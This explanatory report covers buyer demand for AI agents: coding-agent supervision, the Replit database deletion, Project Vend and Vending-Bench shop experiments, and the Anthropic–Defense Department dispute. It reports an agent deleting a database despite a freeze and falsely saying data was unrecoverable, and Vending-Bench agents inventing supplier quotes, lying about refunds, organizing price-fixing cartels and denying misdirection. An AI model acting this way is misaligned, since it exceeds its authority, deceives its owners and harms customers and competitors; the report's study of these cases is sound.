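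Interruptions are also a small part of how programmers steer agents. Baumann and colleagues found that users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in about 46% of the messages they wrote after it had finished a turn. Adding interruptions brings the total to about half.

In sessions where the agent wrote virtually all of the code, which programmers call vibe coding, they corrected it about as often as in other sessions. Vibe coding grew from under 20% of all sessions in February 2026 to more than 50% a few months later. These programmers seem to want a lot of both autonomy and steerability, and to use both within the same hour.

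The extra freedom came with more security flaws. Commits (saved sets of changes) from vibe coding introduced 0.47 detectable flaws per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 for commits that people wrote themselves. Sessions in which the programmer and the agent both wrote code were the cheapest per line and introduced 0.15 flaws per 1,000 lines. A buyer who cared only about cost and safety might therefore choose to share the writing with the agent. But people who publish their logs are probably unusually keen on agents, and they may use different modes for different jobs, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen if a vibe coder started writing half the code.

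### What programmers hand over

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 programmers who use coding agents. 57% watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. They mostly stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or changed more than they asked for (51%). Risky commands were a less common reason (34%).

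Respondents also rated how independently they let the agent work on 11 kinds of task, from close supervision to full independence. They gave it the most freedom in testing and documentation, where about half chose one of the top two ratings, and the least in planning, where 34% did. Grace, by contrast, expected buyers to want this kind of strategic work automated.

But the type of task mattered much less than the person. Differences between programmers explained about 28% of the variation in the ratings, and differences between tasks about 2%. Some people supervise even documentation closely, while others let the agent do the planning alone. *Hedwig* (2026) also starts from a survey in which programmers didn't want a uniform level of control, and presents a system that adjusts how often an agent checks in. A seller that offered only the average amount of freedom would disappoint customers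 who want more and customers who want less.

Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade people to give agents more autonomy. Most wanted the agent to complete its work reliably. More than half also wanted limits on what it could do, a clear view of what it was doing, or a way to reverse it. These programmers want better control before they give agents more freedom, as the companies in EY's survey that could monitor their agents seemed to. But these are stated preferences, and the respondents may be less careful in practice.

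### Approval out of habit

Wu and colleagues listed seven kinds of action, such as running destructive commands or reading passwords, and 64% of the same respondents admitted that they often approved at least one kind without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was 61%. They apparently thought checking the code was enough, even though it wouldn't reveal that the agent had sent a customer's address to the wrong server.

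Programmers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents, which matters because heavy users could both hear about more problems and approve more requests.

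Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They found that people decide whether to approve an agent's request based on its risk, whether it fits the task, how well they know the agent and where it is running. Someone might allow a command on a test machine but refuse it on the live website. Time pressure also affects how closely people check requests. Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since they may reflect fatigue. They also cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. When the agent overstepped its authority, a person had usually approved the action.

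In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, while enterprise customers still had to opt in. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts and that auto mode did at least as well as manual review on every measure the company tested.

An approval rate of 97% is hard to interpret. If nearly all of the agent's requests are for harmless commands, the programmer is right to approve that many, and the prompts mostly waste her time. If she approves without reading, some of those approvals may be mistakes. A classifier could do better in either case because it doesn't get tired. But it can only judge whether a command looks dangerous, and the programmer may know other reasons not to run it, such as bad timing.

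During Anthropic's earlier study, people on these plans had to turn on automatic approval themselves. It is now on by default, so their settings are also weaker evidence of what they want.

### The Replit database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was trying out an agent made by the coding company Replit. He had ordered a freeze on all changes to the code and the live system. He had also told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing" (SFist, 2025).

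The agent deleted the live database anyway. According to Fortune (2025), the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent replied that it had run commands without permission and had panicked when some queries came back empty, though a language model's account of its own motives is weak evidence. The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried and, as LatestLY reports from his posts, the restoration worked.

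The second failure could have done more lasting damage than the first, because if Lemkin had believed the agent, he would have given up on data he could recover. To supervise an agent by watching it, buyers need accurate reports of what it has done and what they can still undo.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He promised Lemkin a refund and, as NDTV reports, an investigation into the cause. The company also announced three changes to the product:

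| Change | What it would have done in Lemkin's case |
|---|---|
| Automatic separation of the database for development from the live one | Kept the agent's test commands away from the real records |
| Better tools for restoring earlier versions | Made the deletion easier to reverse |
| A mode for planning and discussion only | Let him work with the agent during the freeze without giving it the power to act |

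These changes limit what a disobedient agent can destroy, but they don't make it better at following instructions. Lemkin's freeze was only an instruction, which the agent could disobey, and Masad's promise of a planning mode suggests that the product had no reliable way to enforce a freeze. Replit could make the changes within days or weeks, but guaranteeing that a model would never again ignore an order would have been much harder.

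The press coverage doesn't establish how many customers left, if any, so we can't say how much business a company loses after a failure like this. Lemkin initially wrote that he would never trust Replit again, according to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*. Days later he told Fortune that the company's changes were "good, important steps on a journey", though he thought such tools weren't yet ready for many commercial uses. His anger shows that he cared about control, and Replit's quick response shows that it expected other customers to care too.

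### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a company that gradually gave up some control to get more work done, unlike Replit's customer, whose loss of control was accidental. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of this medium-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed set of code changes that colleagues normally review before the company merges it into the product.

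He and colleagues followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share that an AI system reviewed | About 19% | About 84% |
| Share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | About 39% | About 21% |

The company reached its target in the tenth month, though AI may not account for all of the increase. He and colleagues compared developers with their coworkers in the same month and estimated that AI, at April 2026 levels of use, had raised output by about 46%. They found little sign that people had cheated by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the typical pull request had grown from 35 lines to 61.

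Human review couldn't keep up. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of human reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. People reviewed at least twice as many pull requests as before but commented on a smaller share. Most of the additional human reviews were approvals without comment.

The company's behavior suggests that it valued output more than having a person check every change. But its target counted only merged pull requests, so developers got no credit toward it for reviewing a colleague's code. Managers may also have let review decline without deciding that they wanted less of it. A target for careful reviews might have led to more of them and fewer pull requests.

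So far, the company doesn't seem to have suffered for it. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed about the same, and developers didn't make unusually many fixes after AI-written changes. But He and colleagues couldn't see outages, undiscovered defects or how hard the code would be to maintain. The company was also unusually enthusiastic about AI and put no limit on what its engineers could spend on it, so others may not get the same results.

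Evidence from elsewhere is less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public code from 224 organizations that work on AI. Around 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI got a review from someone other than the author, and the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappears when the analysis weights the results by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it.

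### Why revenue can't settle the question

Customers are paying for capable agents. Anthropic's run rate, which projects recent revenue over a full year, reportedly rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to over $47 billion in May 2026. Anthropic also reports that people who use Claude Code spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

This growth is evidence against the idea that buyers want only chatbots, but it doesn't show which qualities of an agent they are paying for. Two programmers might each pay $100 a month for the same agent, one because she likes being able to leave it running through lunch and the other because he likes that it drops an approach as soon as he objects. Their payments would look the same in Anthropic's revenue, which also includes products other than Claude Code.

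Many business customers pay by the token, so sellers earn more when an agent works longer, even if it accomplishes no more. At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on Claude Code rose about twentyfold between July 2025 and April 2026, from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times. In the Stanford sessions, vibe coding used roughly three times as many tokens per line as shared coding. Sellers who charge by the token therefore have a reason besides customer demand to encourage autonomy.

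Anthropic's evidence for auto mode has a similar problem. Users at Team and Enterprise customers that adopted it produced about 25% more pull requests. The freedom may have made them more productive, or busy programmers may have been the first to turn it on.

### What researchers leave out

Buyers would find it easier to choose an agent for its steerability if someone measured it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that research on coding agents focuses too much on autonomy. Researchers build harder and harder tasks, let the agent work alone, and count how many it solves. Wang and colleagues think the main obstacles for users are now that agents misunderstand what people want, produce work that is hard to check, and are difficult to redirect. For example, on one widely used set of tasks, agents' solutions were consistently longer than the reference solutions, even when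 they passed the tests, which leaves programmers with more code to read.

Wang and colleagues call steerability "weakly supported" in current systems and propose a way to score it. A user intervenes partway through a task, and the score compares what the agent does next with what the user intended:

Steerability = average similarity(what the agent does after the intervention, what the user wanted it to do)

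If the programmer tells the agent to leave the payment page alone, it scores close to 1 if it goes straight back to the dates and close to 0 if it apologizes but continues with the payment page. Wang and colleagues also want agents to identify the important choices in a task and offer them to the user before acting. Otherwise, even if an agent responded perfectly to corrections, the programmer would only find out about its choices afterwards.

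The proposal also helps explain why researchers have concentrated on autonomy. A computer can check in seconds whether code passes a test, but scoring steerability requires someone to interrupt the agent and then work out what it should have done. There may be several good answers, and Wang and colleagues leave open how to measure the similarity between two courses of action.

Researchers have begun to fill the gap by simulating the user. Baumann and colleagues describe two new tests, SWE-Together and SWE-Interact, that draw on their recorded sessions to simulate a programmer working with an agent over many turns. These tests are closer to how people work, but a simulated user may be more patient or consistent than a real one. Someone choosing between two agents can easily look up which solves more hard problems but may have to try both to learn which takes correction better.

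## Project Vend and Vending-Bench: agents told to run a shop for profit

Since early 2025, Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI systems, has had AI agents run shops, first in a simulation and then in the real world. An agent that runs a shop may go for days without hearing from its owner, while a programmer can correct a coding agent every few minutes. A bad order on Monday can leave the shop short of cash on Friday. The experiments show what a buyer might get by asking for profit and leaving the rest to the agent, but they aren't evidence of what buyers choose, because nobody bought these agents.

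### A simulated vending machine

*Vending-Bench*, by Andon Labs' founders (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), gives an agent $500 and a simulated vending machine that costs $2 a day to operate. The agent looks up wholesalers, orders by email and waits a few days for delivery. A second agent, which stands in for a human helper, stocks the machine, sets the prices and collects the cash. Another language model writes the wholesalers' replies, and a formula calculates daily sales from the prices, the choice of products, the weather and the day of the week.

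A run lasts 2,000 messages, but it ends early if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's net worth, which includes its cash, the money still in the machine, and its unsold stock at the wholesale price. An agent with $300 in the bank, $50 in the machine and 200 cans that cost $1 each would score $550.

Each model had five runs. For comparison, one person with no preparation played the agent's part for five hours.

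| | Average net worth | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
| Human (one attempt) | $844 | $844 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 |

Every step was easy, and the agents' failures came mostly from losing track of what was going on. Typically, an agent tried to restock on the morning a delivery was due, before it had arrived, and got an error. A person would have tried again later. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet still had $476 but concluded that the business had failed, declared it closed, and then reported the $2 daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a supplier one second's notice of legal action over goods that had already arrived. An o3-mini agent wrote its commands in the wrong format for about 1,300 messages, so none of them ran.

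Full memory doesn't explain these failures. Most of the models kept selling after their memory filled up, Sonnet for another 51 days, and the date a model's memory filled was only weakly correlated with the date it stopped selling.

Backlund and Petersson say the agents lacked "long-term coherence", by which they mean the ability to keep performing a task over a long period. This is different from having consistent preferences. The agent that wrote to the FBI may have had consistent preferences, but it had a false belief about its business and didn't check it. An agent that runs the machine well for a year has long-term coherence in this sense, whether it is serving its owner or itself.

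### A fridge in Anthropic's office

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, an experiment described in Anthropic's *Project Vend*. The shop was a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. The model, which staff nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked over Slack to its customers, who were Anthropic employees. Its instructions were to generate profits as the owner of the business. Andon Labs' staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee.

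The shop lost money. One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which sells online for $15, and Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. Another asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, and more orders followed. Claudius bought a lot of metal cubes and priced them below what it had paid, which caused the shop's steepest loss. Employees also talked it into giving them discount codes and free goods. When one of them pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when nearly every customer was an employee, Claudius agreed and announced that it would drop the codes, but it was offering them again within days.

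For about a day, Claudius also claimed to be human. It said it had signed a contract in person at the address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family, and it promised to deliver orders wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic doesn't know what caused this.

Anthropic suspects that Claude gave in to customers so readily because it was trained to be a helpful assistant. In an ordinary chat, the person typing is usually the person the assistant works for. But the shop's customers wanted low prices and its owner wanted high ones, so an agent that tried to please customers worked against the owner. Claude did refuse requests that its training had clearly ruled out, such as orders for sensitive items and questions about how to make harmful substances, but its training hadn't clearly ruled out selling tungsten at a loss.

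### A checklist and a chief executive

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) covers the second phase, in which Claudius ran on the newer Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic gave it a customer database, a record of what it had paid for each item, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and a way to collect payment before placing an order. Anthropic still did not let it pay for purchases itself, so that it always had to check with a person first.

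One of the most useful changes was requiring Claudius to research the price and delivery date of a new product before quoting them. Its prices went up and its delivery estimates got longer, but both were now realistic. Weeks with a loss became rare, and the business expanded to New York and London. In this case, the owner increased profit partly by giving the agent less freedom.

Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, another Claude agent called Seymour Cash. Cash set sales targets, and Claudius needed its approval for financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash granted requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. On some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Anthropic thinks the shop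 may have started making money despite Cash, which used the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. A company that uses one copy of a model to supervise another may have the same problem.

We can't tell how much each change contributed, because Anthropic made several of them together. The customers had also grown tired of haggling.

Claudius still came close to breaking the law. Claudius and Cash were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, until an employee mentioned that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius, which had no authority to hire anyone, offered an employee a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage.

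Anthropic then let Wall Street Journal reporters try the system in their newsroom. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that the agent started with $1,000 and bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. The reporters eventually talked it into giving away its entire stock.

In 2026 Andon Labs opened a full-sized shop in San Francisco. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the company gave Luna, an agent based on Claude, $100,000, a corporate credit card and two human employees to manage. The rent is $7,500 a month. By September the shop was losing money fast, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Andon Labs' founders say they want to learn what the agent can't handle, not make a profit from retail.

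### "Do whatever it takes"

In Vending-Bench 2, the successor to the original simulation, an agent again starts with $500 but runs the business for a full simulated year. Suppliers may go out of business or try to overcharge it, deliveries may come late, and customers may demand refunds. The score is now just the bank balance at the end of the year. According to Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the agent is told to "do whatever it takes" to maximize that balance.

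| Model | Average final balance over five runs |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | $3,591 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | $5,478 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |

Radio Royal's *Claude Opus 4.6* reported the first three scores in February 2026. The others come from the leaderboard on Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* in late September. Newer agents are much better at keeping a business going, but Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a good human strategy could earn about $63,000, four times Astra's balance.

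Claude Opus 4.6 made some of its money dishonestly. It told one supplier that other distributors were charging only 50 to 80 cents for chips, but Inc. reports that, according to Andon Labs, the model had made those quotes up. It also lied to customers about paying refunds. In the Arena, Andon Labs' competitive version of the test, several agents have machines at the same location and can email each other. There, Opus 4.6 organized a price-fixing cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. It also deliberately sent competitors to expensive suppliers and later denied doing so.

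Two later Anthropic models, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, behaved much like Opus 4.6. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often, and that the company found no other deception. But Opus 4.8 earned much less than Opus 4.7, sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers, and accepted supplier prices about twice as high. Honesty may explain some of that difference, since inventing a rival's offer is one way to get a lower price, but it doesn't explain the money lost to scams.

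The next model, Fable 5, went back to lying to suppliers. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes other business simulations in which it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. It still earned less than Opus 4.7. In five Arena runs, it was the only model that proposed fixing prices. It finished behind both Opus 4.8, which accepted such proposals, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which never did. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 had also beaten Opus 4.7 with clean tactics, though its source was OpenAI's chief executive, citing Andon Labs' results. An agent can evidently win without cheating, although cheating may raise a given model's balance.

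TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 took the record in July with the help of invented supplier bids. According to TechFeed, it came second in that month's Arena round with about $7,000, behind GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400. GPT-6 Astra has since beaten the record by more than $4,000, but the leaderboard gives only balances, so it doesn't show whether Astra cheated. *AutoVend* (2026), which introduces a newer test of vending agents, argues that final outcomes reveal little about why an agent succeeded. Some newer tests therefore trace gains and losses to particular actions.

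### Whose goal was it?

Opus 4.6 may have just been following its instruction, which asked for the highest possible balance by any means and didn't mention honesty. Grace predicted roughly this behavior from a system that searches widely for ways to reach a loosely stated goal. Fable 5 planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so that it could dictate his prices. Andon Labs calls this power-seeking, but power over a competitor helps make money whether that goal is the owner's or the agent's.

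The instruction can't be the whole explanation, though, because some models behaved well on the same kind of task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to collude, reasoning that integrity mattered more than short-term gains.

Alternatively, some of these models may have a goal of their own, such as acquiring money or power, which they would keep even if the owner assigned a different one. Vending-Bench can't show whether they would, because the owner never changes the instruction. Sonnet 4.5 arguably came closest to showing a goal of its own, because it stuck to a value that nobody had asked for and that might have cost it money. Anthropic tries to give its models values like this one.

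Andon Labs suggests that models tend to misbehave when their training has rewarded misbehavior. Such training could leave a model with a habit of cheating on many kinds of task without giving it any lasting aim.

The models may also have cheated because the shop was simulated and nobody would get hurt. *Claude Opus 4.6* (Manthorpe, 2026) reports that the model recognized it was in a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers weren't real. Opus 4.8 noted that the simulation allowed agents to coordinate prices by message, and then raised its main drink prices by about 34%. Models that cheat in a simulation may not cheat when running a real shop.

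But this doesn't fit everything Fable 5 did. In one run it called price fixing unethical "even in a simulation" and later considered proposing it anyway and calling it market stabilization. It also refused to commit insurance fraud when Andon Labs tried to get it to, although the fraud would have hurt nobody either. Andon Labs speculates that Fable 5 avoids whatever would be easy to detect. The company warns against reading too much into one test, and a model's written reasoning may not show why it acted.

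A few changes to the simulation would help separate the explanations. The table shows what each one predicts.

| Change | The agent is doing what the owner asked | The agent has its own goal of making money | The agent is treating it as a game |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner forbids price fixing and invented quotes | It stops | It looks for a way around the ban | It probably stops, because the rules have changed |
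| The owner closes the business after six months | It hands over the money | It tries to keep trading | It hands over the money |
| The agent learns that its customers are real | It carries on cheating | It carries on cheating | It starts paying refunds |

Even if the models cheated only because they recognized a simulation, a buyer would still have reason to worry, because an agent can mistake a real shop for a test. Claudius would have had some grounds for that mistake, since Andon Labs secretly acted as its wholesaler, and Claudius discovered that it was talking to customers over Slack when its instructions had said email.

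### What the final balance leaves out

The balance at the end of the simulated year doesn't include anything the owner might have to pay later. When an agent promises a refund and doesn't send it, its score goes up, but in a real shop the owner would still owe the money. Price fixing can also lead to fines and lawsuits, and courts may hold the owner responsible for what the agent did.

Suppose an agent with no limits would earn $8,000 in a year, and one that pays its refunds and sets prices without colluding would earn $6,500. If the first agent's conduct has a 10% chance of leading to claims that cost the owner $30,000, the expected cost is $3,000, which reduces the agent's value to $5,000. The owner should prefer the honest agent whenever the chance of such claims is above 5%. But the honest agent still has to keep the machine stocked all year. An agent that closes the shop and writes to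 the FBI after a late delivery avoids price-fixing but also stops making sales.

As with the invoice agent, the owner has less reason to prevent losses that fall on other people. Few customers will sue over a $2 candy bar, so she could profit from withholding refunds. A cartel is riskier for her because the authorities could investigate it.

She could write the limits she wants into the instructions, though she probably wouldn't think to include onion futures. So she also needs an agent that works out the obvious limits for itself, or one that can't do much damage when it doesn't. Claudius, for example, couldn't pay for its own purchases, and an owner worried about cartels could stop her agent from emailing competitors.

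A buyer can't use the simulation to estimate how likely a legal claim is, because nobody in it can sue. In the real office shop, Claude's usual fault was generosity, which cost the owner money but cheated no customers. However, that shop used older models, which were instructed to make profits but not to do "whatever it takes", so it doesn't show how Opus 4.6 would treat real customers. A more useful test for a buyer would run one model in the same shop with and without written limits. The difference between the two balances would be the cost of the limits, which the buyer could compare with the cost of the claims they prevent.

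## The dispute between the US Department of Defense and Anthropic

In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now also calls itself the Department of War, was in a dispute with Anthropic over limits that the company had set on the use of its model Claude. The supplier wrote these limits, unlike those that the owner of a vending machine can write into her agent's instructions. The department had used Claude for about two years and thought highly of it, but wanted to decide for itself what to use Claude for.

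### From a $200 million agreement to a blacklisting

The fullest public account of the dispute is the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin ruled on one of Anthropic's two lawsuits. US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the department used Claude Gov, a group of models Anthropic made for national security work. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

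Anthropic's terms for this work were looser than its terms for ordinary customers, and allowed uses such as analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. But they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks people without a person deciding to. The department knew this when it gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

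In fall 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept those two. On January 9, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his staff to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services.

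Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but gave it three days to accept. He threatened to designate the company a supply chain risk if it didn't, a label that lets the department exclude a company's products. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later observed that Hegseth was treating Claude as a danger to national security in one threat and as essential in the other.

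Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the department up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and said no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He made the designation formal on March 3. A day later Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei and written the risk assessment, wrote "we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about a new draft contract.

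### Contract terms, trained refusals and technical restrictions

Reports on the dispute often refer to Claude's "guardrails", which can mean contract terms that forbid a use, Claude's own refusal to help with it, or a separate technical system that blocks it. A customer could break the contract terms and still use Claude for the forbidden purpose, but not if a technical system blocked that use.

The Northern District of California describes all three for Claude:

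| Limit | Ordinary commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Customers accept a usage policy | A looser policy with the two prohibitions, which Anthropic can't enforce by technical means |
| Refusals trained into the model | Anthropic trains the model to decline some requests | Anthropic trains these models too, but adapts them to national security users |
| Technical restrictions | Safeguards detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes block it | A monitor records risk scores that Anthropic can't see, and it can't block anything |

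The negotiations were about the contract terms. Deleting the two prohibitions wouldn't have changed any of Claude's answers, and Anthropic couldn't see the department's prompts to check whether the department was complying with them.

In court, the government also relied on the fact that Claude is trained to refuse some requests. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude had declined some requests from scientists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, and Lin found no sign that the CDC was unhappy with the result.

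The government's claims about technical restrictions fared worse. Michael had written that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. Anthropic gave unrebutted evidence that it can't access a model already on the department's systems. To change anything, it would have to train a new model, which the department would test before using. The government then dropped the claim and argued that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future model before delivering it.

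The government's lawyers wrote that the department was worried about secret changes no matter what rights its contract gave it. Lin took this to mean that Anthropic couldn't have avoided the designation just by accepting the department's terms.

### Why the department wanted the last word

The department's best argument is that publicly accountable officials should decide how a country fights. Voters can remove a president, Congress can pass laws, and courts can enforce those laws, but none of these bodies chose Anthropic's executives. If the law permits an operation and the responsible officials have ordered it, a software company seems to have no standing to forbid it. A military that buys from dozens of suppliers would also find it hard to plan if each supplier had its own list of forbidden missions.

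The department denied that it wanted to do what Anthropic's terms prohibited. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that in February the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If he was right, the department objected to a supplier having any say in how it used AI.

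Even a narrow prohibition can give the supplier a say, because somebody has to interpret it. For example, a warship might have a gun that fires at incoming missiles too fast for a sailor to approve each shot. If the gun fired at a piloted plane, the navy might call this ordinary self-defense, while the supplier might call it lethal autonomous warfare. Michael stated in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December 2025 meeting that the department would need to call the company in real time for an exception. Such a call would be impractical with a missile approaching.

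Anthropic disputes that it sought such a role. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that operational decisions belong to the military and that his two exceptions concern broad areas of use. Lin found no evidence that the company had asked for control over operations beyond its usage policy.

The department was also alarmed when an Anthropic executive asked one of its software vendors about Claude's use in an operation. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), the operation was the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection, and nobody at the company tried to intervene. Still, an officer who depends on a tool may reasonably worry when its maker asks how she used it.

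In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), a fellow at the America First Policy Institute who had filed a brief supporting the department, makes a moderate version of its case. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. But he argues that a supplier creates uncertainty about military operations if it sells a system those operations depend on while keeping control over some lawful uses.

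### Why Anthropic kept two exceptions

Anthropic gave a different reason for each exception. Its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) argued that today's models aren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and would endanger American troops as well as civilians. Amodei had told Michael that his proposals came from knowing how these models fail. On this argument, the exception reflected a limit of the product and could end once the models were reliable enough.

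The department could answer that it tests every model itself, so it needed a warning rather than a ban. But a buyer has less reason for caution when other people bear much of the loss, as with the invoice agent. Here those people include civilians near a battlefield, who have no part in the contract.

Anthropic's objection to mass surveillance was mainly about rights, and it helps explain why a contract allowing "all lawful uses" didn't satisfy the company. Amodei argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Such a contract would allow any of them that legislators had not yet prohibited. For example, an agency might lawfully obtain the location records of a million people but lack the staff to read them. If a model could read them all and write a diary of each person's movements, the agency would learn far more without breaking any law.

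Anthropic also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. This is an argument about control, because even a buyer who doesn't care about privacy might want to avoid surveillance that the user didn't ask for.

Anthropic said that, as far as it knew, the exceptions had never affected a government mission. This suggests that they had hindered the department little and protected few people so far, and that the dispute was mostly about future uses and who would decide on them. Anthropic also repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

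### Two laws, two rulings

Hegseth had used two laws to designate Anthropic a risk, and on March 9 the company challenged the designations in separate courts. Both cases were about whether the department could officially label the company a risk and make its contractors stop using Claude, not whether the department had to keep buying Claude itself. Lin wrote that it was free to choose its AI supplier.

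| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court |
| Risk | An adversary may sabotage or subvert a national security system | Any person may manipulate a product in a way that disrupts or otherwise affects its function |
| Does the supplier need a bad motive? | Yes | No, according to the majority |
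| Ruling | August 27: designation unlawful | September 25: designation lawful, by 2 to 1 |

Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it in public, and that it had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Section 3252 targets secret sabotage, and that openly insisting on a contract term is unrelated to sabotage. She thought the official reasons looked like a pretext. Michael's friendly email of March 4 reinforced that view, since he had described Anthropic as hostile only two days earlier, but she wrote that she would have reached the same conclusion without the email.

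Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), reasoned that Anthropic manipulates how Claude functions because it deliberately trains Claude to refuse some uses. RedState quotes him as having no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but he didn't think intentions mattered under the law at issue.

According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority relied on Claude's refusals to answer researchers' questions at one agency and on Anthropic's assertion that a potential military operation would violate its terms. Lin read the record differently on both points, noting that the refusals came from the commercial model and that Amodei had approved the use of Claude in the operation his executive had asked about.

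Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority also feared an overly constrained model might shut down during an important operation. The government no longer claimed that Anthropic could interfere with Claude Gov after delivering it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the court still thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

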